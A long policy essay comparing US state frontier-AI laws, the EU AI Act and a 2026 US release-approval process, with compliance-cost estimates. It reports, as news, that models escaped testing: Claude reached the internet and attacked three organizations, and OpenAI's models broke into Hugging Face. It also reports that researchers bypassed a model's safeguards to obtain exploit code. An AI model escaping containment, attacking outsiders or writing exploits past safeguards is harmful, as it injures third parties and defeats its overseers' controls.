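OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for SB 315 in Illinois. OpenAI argued that a law focused on the most capable models lets smaller companies thrive (Schweikert, 2026, *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*). Anthropic and others asked for the amendments, which clarified who could be an auditor and moved the deadline from 2027 to 2028. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, objected that start-ups with few or no lawyers would have to spend scarce capital on audits. But he told Reed that apart from the audits "everything else is defensible" (Reed, 2026, *Pritzker signs AI regulation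 critics say harms innovation, 'picks winners'*).

Kudon's objection is hard to reconcile with the text, because only companies with more than $500 million in revenue need an auditor. His concern about adapted models is stronger. He argues that small companies that build on open-source models above the compute threshold will often meet the law's definition. The definition of a frontier model does count the original training run along with any later modification, so a start-up that lightly retrains a very large open-weight model might count as a frontier developer, though the law is unclear. If it does, it must provide the short report and incident disclosures, which it should be able to manage without a compliance department.

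This history only partly fits the claim that incumbents wanted the rules. OpenAI opposed a bill that could have blocked a release, then supported one that mostly requires it to publish its plans and follow them. That support resembles a former congressional staffer's account to Wei and colleagues, in which a large company asks lawmakers to turn its existing practices into law. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, wrote that it would require few changes from most AI companies.

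These laws exempt small competitors from nearly every expensive requirement, so they don't fit the usual claim that incumbents want rules that keep them out. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made the same point in defending his company. If OpenAI and Anthropic gain an advantage, it is more likely to be over another large company with a weaker safety program. Large companies also disagreed with one another. The Chamber of Progress, whose partners include Google and Andreessen Horowitz according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*, opposed SB 315.

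A desire for uniform rules better explains OpenAI's support. In Illinois, OpenAI spoke of creating a national standard, and a company that sells in every state has good reason to prefer a few mild, consistent laws to dozens of differing ones.

OpenAI's support for another Illinois bill, SB 3444, is clearer evidence of self-interest. The bill would have shielded frontier developers from liability for causing 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic opposed it. Such a shield would protect the companies that train the largest models and leave outsiders to bear the harm from an accident. It would also reduce regulation, and most of the experts in Wei and colleagues' study expected companies to seek such reductions.

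### What compliance costs

Rinehart asked several leading chatbots to read the June 2025 draft of the RAISE Act and estimate how many hours a frontier model company would need to comply. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year.

Rinehart had tried the method a few months earlier in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), asking ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and comparing their answers with official estimates. For a proposed federal rule that would have made AI developers report to the Commerce Department, the official figure worked out to 333 hours per company. ChatGPT's estimate was 280 hours, Grok's was 380 and Claude's was 1,140. For a California privacy rule with an official estimate of 120 hours, Claude's and Grok's estimates ranged from 400 to 580.

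Rinehart suspects that the official figures are too low, but the chatbots' figures could be too high. Nobody compared either set with the hours that companies worked, and he calls all the estimates "heroic". One chatbot answer available online, *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, allots 400 to 600 hours to writing the safety protocol, with no company records to support the figure. The estimates also cover a draft that was stricter than the final law.

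They are still useful for a rough calculation. The table converts them to dollars at three hourly rates from Rinehart's earlier article and compares the first-year cost with $500 million in revenue and with a $100 million training run. The $100 million figure comes from *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a website supporting the bill that put the cost of training a model with 10^26 FLOP at over $100 million.

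| Hourly rate | First year | Share of $500 million revenue | Share of a $100 million training run | Each later year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $42.67 (compliance officer) | $46,000–$120,000 | 0.01–0.02% | 0.05–0.12% | $12,000–$68,000 |
| $100.61 (lawyer) | $108,000–$283,000 | 0.02–0.06% | 0.11–0.28% | $28,000–$161,000 |
| $148 (security consultant) | $158,000–$416,000 | 0.03–0.08% | 0.16–0.42% | $41,000–$237,000 |

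AI companies pay their safety researchers much more than this. But even at 2,810 hours, the average hour would have to cost about $1,780 for the total to reach 1% of $500 million. The estimate would have to be badly wrong for the paperwork alone to determine which companies survive.

An executive whom Rinehart cites put the cost of the proposed federal reporting rule higher, at $570,000 to $815,500 a year. She ran a cryptocurrency payments company, so her figure isn't a frontier developer's account of its own costs either. The top of her range is less than 0.2% of $500 million.

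### The cost of training

The cost of computing is a much larger obstacle to new frontier developers, and it would exist without any safety law. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites estimates that the computation used to train the average frontier model has grown four- to fivefold a year and that chips become 1.65 times as efficient each year. If the cost of using a chip and the length of a training run stay the same, the cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of about 2.4 (4 ÷ 1.65) to 3.0 (5 ÷ 1.65) each year.

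At those rates, a company that spent $100 million on a model would need to spend roughly $590 million to $920 million to stay at the frontier two years later. The increase is more than a thousand times the highest first-year compliance cost in the table. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues made the same argument about billion-dollar training runs.

Kumar and Manning counted only two publicly available models above 10^26 FLOP in April 2025, before any of the three laws had passed. The laws can't have caused that concentration, though they could still add to it.

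### A fixed threshold when computing gets cheaper

Better chips raise the cost of staying at the frontier, because developers use them to train ever larger models, but they lower the cost of any fixed amount of computation. Under the same assumptions, a run of 10^26 FLOP that cost $100 million in 2024 would cost about $37 million in 2026 and $13 million in 2028, so many more companies could afford one.

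Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 81 models will exceed the 10^26 FLOP threshold by the end of 2028, with a 90% range of 45 to 148. They assume that the computation used for AI grows about 4.1 times a year, that 30% to 40% of it goes to training models that developers release, and that developers divide this share between large and small models as they did from 2017 to 2023. They forecast that a law covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would instead capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year, with no strong upward trend.

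The forecast counts models, and one company can release several. It also includes models that developers release only in places like China, where American state laws don't apply. But its data leave out less notable models, and it doesn't count companies that adapt another developer's models.

SB 1047 partly addressed this problem. The state could have changed the bill's compute threshold from 2027, but the minimum training cost of $100 million would have remained and risen with inflation. A company that trained a model for $13 million in 2028 would have had no duties under the bill. Under the three laws that replaced it, the same company would count as a frontier developer, but the costly duties would apply only if it had $500 million in revenue. The fixed compute threshold will therefore mostly extend the short reports and incident disclosures to smaller companies.

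### Staying below $500 million

Kudon also argues that $500 million is not much revenue in a fast-growing industry. The Illinois definition does not adjust this threshold for inflation, so more companies will exceed it as the industry grows.

A company just below the revenue threshold has little reason to stay there. At a 10% profit margin, it would need another $4.2 million in sales, less than 1% of its revenue, to cover the highest first-year cost in the table, $416,000. Splitting the business in two wouldn't keep it below the threshold, because the law adds up the revenue of companies under common control.

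In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating companies rather than models, with a main trigger such as yearly spending on AI research and development. They argued that the amount of computation used in training is an increasingly poor guide to what a model can do, and that many of the risks depend on how a company behaves across all its models. A spending trigger would cover the start-up with $5 billion from investors and no sales, and it would spare a small firm that cheaply retrained someone else's model. The state laws partly follow this approach because their revenue threshold applies to the company, but that threshold matters only if the company trains a large enough model.

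### Complying in several states

Businesses often object that separate state laws multiply costs. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes New York's law as yet another unique standard, partly because of its 72-hour deadline. But a company that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline, and it can use almost the same framework in each state. Latham & Watkins expects a developer ready for the California and New York laws to need only modest adjustments for Illinois, aside from the audit.

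The objection would be stronger if many more states passed laws and each required different work. At $416,000 a state, compliance in all 50 would cost about $21 million, or roughly 4% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and 0.1% for one with $20 billion. Matching laws therefore help the smallest companies above the threshold most. Illinois also lets a developer comply by following a federal standard, if the state has designated one as equivalent.

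### The Illinois audits

The audits could cost much more than the disclosures, but their price is unknown. Bos (2026), testifying for the trade association NetChoice in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act Opposition Testimony*, argued that the law requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards that do not yet exist for frontier models. She also said the burden would fall hardest on start-ups and smaller companies, but gave no dollar figure. CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* raises the same practical problem from the accountants' side.

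Latham & Watkins expects few qualified auditors at first, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety and AI safety researchers may never have done a formal audit. A shortage would raise prices, and the largest developers could reserve the best auditors early. The committee that proposed audits for California wanted to wait until 2030 so that the profession could grow, while Illinois allows until 2028.

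A $5 million audit would cost 1% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and 0.025% for one with $20 billion. At a 10% profit margin, the smaller company would need $50 million in extra sales to cover the audit, which might make some owners hesitate to grow. The real gap should be smaller, because an auditor has more models, staff and documents to examine at a larger company. An auditor also has less to check when a company promises less in its framework.

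The audit requirement may spread before anyone knows how much it will cost. DLA Piper (2026) reports that Virginia has ordered a study of independent verification of AI systems. Two members of Congress have circulated a draft bill that would have the federal government license the auditors.

### The four questions applied to the state laws

The largest companies bear most of the cost. Among them, the smallest pay the most relative to their size, and the audits could widen that difference.

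It is too early to measure the laws' effect on competition. Only California's is in force in 2026, and a dozen covered companies are too few for a statistical comparison like the ones economists made after the GDPR. Moving out of California would not help a developer much, because SB 53 isn't limited to companies based there. New York's law applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates in the state, so a developer that kept its models out of New York after January 2027 would provide clearer evidence of a burden. So would a company that repeatedly trained models just below 10^26 FLOP.

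A delayed or withheld model is weaker evidence unless the developer explains why. According to Schweikert, Anthropic said in 2026 that it could not release its Mythos model to the public because it was too powerful, so that decision was about the model's danger rather than the cost of state paperwork.

Efficiency matters only if the laws protect some firms from others, which they might do in two ways. A capable new company could be spending heavily to grow when it crosses the revenue threshold, so an expensive audit would hurt it more than its older rivals. Published audits could also give cautious customers another reason to prefer large suppliers, as websites did after the GDPR. To help new developers, California's law provides for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, but only if the legislature funds it.

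The benefits don't have to be large to cover the cost of the paperwork. If a dozen companies each spent $416,000 a year, the total would be about $5 million. The laws would cover that cost if they cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident by 1 in 200. If each company also paid $5 million a year for an audit, the total would be about $65 million, and the laws would have to cut the chance by about 1 in 15. For a $100 billion accident, a cut of about 1 in 1,500 would cover the paperwork and the audits.

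Any such reduction depends mostly on the companies' own frameworks. California can fine a company for breaking its published promises, but the company decides how demanding those promises are. A $1 million fine is also small next to a $100 million training run. The audits would at least give Illinois an outside check on whether a company kept its promises. None of these measures would prevent an accident with a model below the thresholds, which was Newsom's objection in 2024.

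## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers far more companies than the American state laws on frontier models, because its rules depend on what people use AI for as well as on how large a model is. It became law in August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. The duties for high-risk uses apply to many small firms, while those for general-purpose models apply mainly to large developers.

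### High-risk uses and general-purpose models

The Act lists high-risk uses, such as grading students or deciding who gets into a school. It also treats AI as high-risk in some products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices. A company that sells a high-risk system must use suitable training data, keep records, inform its customers, make human oversight possible, and test for accuracy and robustness. It also needs a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for keeping its products up to standard.

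Developers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to the companies that build on them, and have a copyright policy. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must also evaluate it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft, and report incidents. This threshold is a tenth of the American one. The Act has no revenue threshold, so a start-up that trained a model above the compute threshold would have the same duties as Google.

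In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can use to show they comply with the Act. According to the think tank interface, the code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to nearly all general-purpose models, while its safety chapter applies only to those with systemic risk. Companies must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within 2 days, a cybersecurity breach within 5 and a death within 10, according to *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act*.

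Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. TechRepublic reports that Meta refused to sign in protest at the law. A company that refuses must still comply with the Act and show its compliance some other way. The largest companies disagreed with one another, as they did in the American debates, so a joint plan to keep competitors out is unlikely.

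### Where the 17% comes from

Critics often claim that the Act adds 17% to the cost of AI. The figure comes from a study for the Commission that predates the final law. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, imagined an AI system that cost €170,000 to develop. They split each planned requirement into tasks and estimated what the tasks would cost:

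| Requirement | Cost |
| --- | --- |
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The total is 17.2% of €170,000. It includes 343 hours of work at €32 an hour and a fifth of one employee's yearly salary. Most experts at the study's workshop thought the hourly rate was too low for AI staff.

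The 17% figure is for a company that was doing none of this work already. When Renda and colleagues allowed for existing practices and for learning over time, the estimated cost fell to €18,629, or 11%. That adjustment is rough too, since they simply assumed existing practices could save a company at most half the cost.

Neither percentage shows whether the Act favors large firms. To estimate the cost for the whole market, Renda and colleagues divided all AI spending into units of €170,000 and assigned each unit the same compliance cost. Under that method, a €17 million system would cost 100 times as much to bring into compliance as a €170,000 one. In practice, a large developer can probably spread much of the compliance cost over more sales.

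### Where the €400,000 comes from

The €400,000 figure is for the quality management system. Renda and colleagues based it on interviews with one expert, Koen Cobbaert of Philips, who described a medical device company with 100 employees and no such system. The company would pay €193,000 to €330,050 to set one up and get its first product approved, plus €71,400 a year, mostly for one full-time employee. The first year would cost €264,400 to €401,450. Each further product would add €13,000 to €37,500.

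Renda and colleagues also estimated the cost for smaller companies, assuming that about half of the set-up cost is the same for every company and the rest rises with the number of staff. The table applies their formula to three sizes of company.

| Employees | First-year cost | Cost per employee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | €177,000–€252,000 | €17,700–€25,200 |
| 50 | €216,000–€319,000 | €4,300–€6,400 |
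| 100 | €264,000–€401,000 | €2,600–€4,000 |

A company with 10 employees pays more than six times as much per employee as one with 100. This difference supports the critics better than the 17% does, although it depends on an assumed split between fixed and variable costs. The figures include €77,000 to €114,000 for outside auditors at a 100-person company. The final Act lets many sellers of high-risk systems assess themselves, so they would avoid most of that expense.

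### How the two figures spread

In 2021 Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that Tech Monitor describes as pro-industry, said the Act would cost the EU economy €31 billion over five years. He also said that a typical small or mid-sized business deploying a high-risk system would face costs of up to €400,000 (*AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*).

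CEPS, a Brussels think tank where some of the study's authors worked, published a correction, *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). In it, CEPS objects that Mueller had apparently applied the 17% to all AI investment, whereas the Commission expected only 5% to 15% of systems to be high-risk. The arithmetic fits this explanation, since the study's higher forecast of EU investment from 2021 to 2025 totals €182 billion, and 17.2% of that is €31 billion. If only 10% of systems are high-risk and companies already do some of the work, the same forecast gives a cost of €2.4 billion, or €4.4 billion with certification.

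The study itself gives €401,450 as the top of its range, so CEPS was less convincing when it suggested that Mueller had reached €400,000 by adding two of the study's figures together. Mueller's mistake was to apply the cost of a quality management system to businesses that deploy AI, when only companies that provide high-risk systems need one.

According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff went further and called it "misleading" to count quality management at all, because most companies making AI systems already had it. That is plausible for makers of medical devices but doubtful for software start-ups, since Renda and colleagues thought small firms were less likely to have such a system.

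Others repeated the numbers but left out some of their conditions. Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, calculated that quality management would cut the profit of an average small firm by 40%, from €1 million to about €600,000. That figure applies to the first year of the most expensive case, and the yearly cost afterwards would be about 7% of profit. Razis, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, applied the 17% to all AI investment in Europe. Both figures still appear in research papers, such as *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) and *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026).

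In a later, higher estimate from 2024, Germany's Federal Statistical Office put the cost of a high-risk system at roughly $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year, according to *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act*. So although many people have misused the €400,000 figure, it may not be too high for some companies.

### The cost for general-purpose models

The 17% figure does not apply to general-purpose models, which are subject to different requirements. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimates the cost of internal and external evaluations, technical documentation and quality management for these models. The table shows the analysis's percentages converted back into euros.

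| Training computation | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 FLOP | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The Future Society, which wanted stricter rules, estimated that the largest model costs 33 times as much to build as the smallest but only 1.7 times as much to bring into compliance. It concluded that all the compliance costs were negligible. Its estimates of these costs may be too high because it used a demanding draft by the European Parliament rather than the final Act and assumed San Francisco salaries.

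The investment figures also look high, because they include the full price of the chips, which a developer can reuse. If a developer used the same chips for five 10^25 FLOP models, the compliance cost would be about 1.2% of the investment in each.

Compliance will also take up a larger share of the cost of developing a model as computing gets cheaper. If a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $37 million in 2026, as trends in chip prices suggest, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $4 million. A compliance cost of €1 million would equal more than a quarter of that, though a smaller share of the total cost including staff. Because the Act has no revenue threshold, it could eventually burden small model developers in a way that the American laws do not.

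### Relief for small firms and the plans to simplify

The Act gives small companies several kinds of relief:

- They get priority and generally free access to regulatory sandboxes, programs in which a company tests a system under a regulator's supervision before selling it.
- Most fines have a maximum that is either a percentage of revenue or a fixed sum. A large company faces whichever is higher and a small one whichever is lower. If the limits are 3% and €15 million, a company with €5 million in revenue risks at most €150,000.
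- They can submit simpler technical documentation, and the smallest can also simplify their quality management.

The Act as enacted in 2024 does not extend its lower cap on fines for small companies to developers of general-purpose models, so a small developer of such models could in principle owe €15 million. The relief for small companies also leaves much of the fixed cost of compliance in place; a company with ten employees, for example, still needs someone to run its quality system.

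Late technical standards made compliance even harder. *Making digital regulation work* describes plans for about 35 standards, most of them due at the end of 2025 or in early 2026. A company needs 6 to 12 months to implement one standard, but most high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026. A large company can pay lawyers to guess what the standards will require, but a small one may have to wait until they are published.

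In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk duties until the standards were ready, with final deadlines of December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products. It also proposed to extend some of the relief to mid-sized companies. According to a Council of the EU summary, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, would also oversee many of the systems built on them and run an EU-wide sandbox from 2028. The Commission explained that consultations during 2025 had revealed problems in applying the Act.

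In *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, Bonefeld-Dahl (2026) argued on behalf of the trade association DIGITALEUROPE that simplification should go further and remove extra costs for makers of machinery and medical devices. The €31 billion in the title refers to costs in those industries, so it does not confirm Mueller's identical 2021 figure.

### Dependence on a few providers

A company that builds a high-risk system on someone else's model needs information from the model's developer. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025) reports that this information is hard to get, particularly for open-source models. A large provider that supplies complete paperwork could therefore win customers from a cheaper open-weight model, much as websites favored Google after the GDPR.

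Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, use a mathematical model to examine what happens when customers find it hard to leave an AI provider:

1. The provider chooses how much to open its system to inspection and how much to spend on preventing harm.
2. The customer buys if the provider's openness meets a fixed minimum, then decides how closely to monitor the system.
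3. Harm may occur. The regulator can penalize the provider only if there is evidence.

The provider offers only the minimum openness, because more would cost money and make penalties more likely. The customer benefits from monitoring only if it can use what it finds to get compensation or threaten to leave. If leaving is expensive, the customer monitors less, so the provider expects fewer penalties and spends less on safety.

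In their example, the chance of harm is 60% if the provider does nothing to prevent it. The result depends on the switching cost, which they measure on an arbitrary scale:

| Switching cost | Independent audits | Chance of harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | None | 37% |
| 1 | None | 27% |
| 1 | Strong | 0% |

The provider meets the same minimum in every row, so its paperwork doesn't show the difference in safety. Under the paper's equations, audits this strong would eliminate the harm even with a switching cost of 9.

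Burnat and Davidson chose these numbers for illustration. They also assume that everyone knows the risk and that the minimum and the switching cost stay fixed. Their model has only one provider, so it cannot show that compliance helps large providers against rivals.

That conclusion also requires the law itself to raise the cost of switching. If a company changes the model inside a high-risk product, it may have to repeat part of its assessment. Renda and colleagues estimated that an outside assessment of one €170,000 system would cost €16,800 to €23,000. A new provider would have to offer a discount large enough to cover the repeated work and the delay. The advantage would go to whichever provider signed the customer first, even if a later one had a better model. This effect is plausible, but nobody has measured it yet.

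### The first investigations

The AI Office has had the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Its first targets appear to be two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations.

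The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes this as the first test of enforcement. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. As of early December, the Commission had said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

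The fine could reach 3% of yearly sales, which is $600 million for a company with $20 billion in sales. The maximum under California's law is $1 million. Both companies have faced scrutiny even though they signed the Code of Practice.

The case may fail because the Act exempts research. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, which happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk.

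### The four questions applied to the AI Act

Relative to their size, small firms that have never had a quality management system pay the most to comply with the high-risk rules. Large developers bear most of the cost of the rules on general-purpose models and, so far, most of the legal risk.

There is no good measurement of the Act's effect on competition. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* criticizes the 2021 study for estimating only total compliance costs and leaving out prices and any disproportionate effect on small firms. Renda and colleagues did expect the set-up cost to deter new companies more than existing ones, as the environmental review did in cement. Some interviewees said they might avoid regulated uses altogether. A commentator in TechRepublic claims that companies are already delaying launches in Europe,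 but offers this as an impression and gives no count.

The protected firms may be better in some respects. By Renda and colleagues' figures, a company with an existing quality management system saves €75,000 to €155,000 when it enters a high-risk market. This is an advantage in efficiency if the system makes the company's AI safer, but if the system only produces the right documents, the company is benefiting from having been regulated earlier.

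The high-risk rules protect many people who are not customers. A school buys the software that grades its students, but a wrong grade harms the students. If a system grades 10,000 students a year and compliance costs €29,277 a year, compliance is worthwhile if it prevents about €3 of harm per student. If the company also has to spend €401,450 in its first year on a quality management system for this one product, compliance would have to prevent about €43 of harm per student that year.

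Hugging Face and the three organizations that Claude attacked were also outsiders, but the Act does not cover the harm to them if the research exemption applies.

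## United States government control over the release of AI models

The three state laws and the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models do not require developers to get approval before releasing a model. Requiring pre-release approval would give a government much more influence over competition. No American statute requires it for AI, but in June 2026 the Trump administration forced one company to withdraw its two best models and persuaded another to limit a launch.

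### The June order and the withdrawal of Fable 5

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. President Trump responded on June 2 with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, security agencies develop a classified test of models' hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and the developer and the government can choose those partners together.

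The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The legal site Just Security points out that the president could not lawfully have created one without authority from Congress.

A week later, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organizations for defensive security work. On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export license before any foreign person could use either model, even inside the United States. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

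The government had learned that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells access to its models, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model it tested could write the same code, including older Claude models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* gives the case for stepping in, which is that if users could easily bypass the safeguards, Fable might pose the kind of foreseeable danger that brings government intervention in other industries.

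The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

### From one withdrawal to "de facto licensing"

On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had planned to open the model to everyone that day but agreed to a limited release at the administration's request. OpenAI objected to making such a process "the long-term default", according to *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk consultancy RANE. The administration approved a broad launch on July 8.

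Officials finished the voluntary framework by its August 1 deadline. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that they would not reveal its contents or who had seen it. A few days later, after a White House meeting with large technology companies, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, described an exemption that would cover many open-weight developers. But Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported in September that the big companies had read the framework while open-source developers had mostly been unable to. A coalition of left- and right-wing groups was asking the White House to publish it.

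Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, has made the main argument that this amounts to licensing. In August, the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argued that the steps together created a licensing regime, though no single step did. The government had shown what it could do to Anthropic, so OpenAI had good reason to agree to a "voluntary" request two weeks later. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) again called the result a licensing system and noted that outsiders still did not know which models it covered. On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached a similar conclusion in June.

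The label fits June well because the Commerce Department literally required a license for foreign users. Whether it still fits in December is harder to judge, because the framework is secret and outsiders cannot count how many releases the government has delayed since June.

The legal basis was also weak. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls export-control law a strained fit for access to a model that stays on its developer's servers. The Biden administration had planned a specific export category for model weights (a model's trained parameters), but the Trump administration rescinded it in 2025. Anthropic could have sued, but it had its models back in 19 days, and a lawsuit could easily have taken longer. Even weak legal authority can therefore be effective against a company that needs to sell its product now.

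By autumn the administration was also seeking public promises. In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a commitment to independent audits and internal controls. Duball describes this as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. On December 4 the White House said that AI companies would set minimum standards by January 31, 2027, and hire outside auditors, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

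### What Anthropic proposed

Two days before the government acted against Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for more government power over model releases in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compared frontier models to airplanes. He wanted qualified third parties to test them and the government to be able to block or reverse the release of any model that failed.

In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) gives the details. The rules would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 FLOP and also meets one of two financial conditions: more than $500 million in yearly revenue from AI, or more than $1 billion in yearly spending on AI research and development. It would have to test for four risks:

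- help with biological weapons
- help with cyberattacks
- loss of human control over an AI system
- automated research that could make any of these worse

The spending condition closes a gap in the state laws by covering a start-up that spends heavily but has no sales yet.

The framework is milder than the comparison with airplanes suggests. Under the main enforcement option it offers lawmakers, a government agency could act only if a developer had skipped a required report or evaluation, if the evaluator was unqualified, was biased or had too little access, or if an assessment had found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Lawmakers could also require the agency to go to court first and to treat equally capable models alike. Under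 this option, a new company could apparently release its first model without waiting for a certificate.

OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the main difference is that the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block a release. Senator Mark Warner's bill, the Secure AI Act, would not require government approval either. Developers would have to let the government test their models but could ignore its advice, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*.

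| Rule or proposal | Who examines the model | Power to stop a release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2 order, as written | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | None |
| Secure AI Act | Federal agencies, whether or not the developer agrees | None |
| OpenAI's proposal | An evaluator | None |
| Anthropic's proposal | An independent evaluator | Yes, on listed grounds |

### Why approval threatens competition more than disclosure does

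A developer that publishes a safety report late may pay a fine but can keep selling its model, while one that is waiting for approval can't sell the new model at all. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $47 billion a year in May 2026. If the withdrawal cost it 5% of its revenue for 19 days, it lost about $120 million, nearly 300 times the highest estimate of first-year paperwork costs under New York's law. Anthropic still had Opus 4.8 and other models to sell, but a start-up with only one model would have lost all its revenue for those 19 days.

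Approval also depends more on officials' judgment. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had provided only verbal evidence. A published standard would help, and Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each method of bypassing safeguards on four criteria: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. But large companies are writing this standard and could favor safeguards they already use.

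Officials with this much discretion can also reward friends. Conner imagines a president who blocks one company's model and approves a competitor's after investing in that competitor. Anthropic had been in a dispute with the administration for months over military uses of its models, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that this dispute, more than fear of the model, explains the June directive, though nobody has proved this. The administration treated OpenAI more gently, but OpenAI had also agreed in advance to limit its launch.

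The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, warns that an administration can also ask for favors in return for approval. When Fable returned, Anthropic promised the government early access to important models, dedicated staff and a significant amount of computing power. These may be sensible safety measures, but if they become an informal condition of approval, a small developer won't be able to offer the same.

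### Open-weight models cannot be recalled

The June directive worked because Fable ran on servers that Anthropic controlled or could cut off. If Anthropic had published the model's weights on June 9, people could have copied them by June 12, and no order to Anthropic would have removed those copies. A regulator can therefore stop an open-weight model only before its release, which is a reason to review it for longer or refuse approval when in doubt.

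Anthropic could fix Fable by adding a classifier on its own systems, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without one. If regulators required a classifier on every powerful model, they would in effect ban powerful open-weight models, even if the rule never mentioned them.

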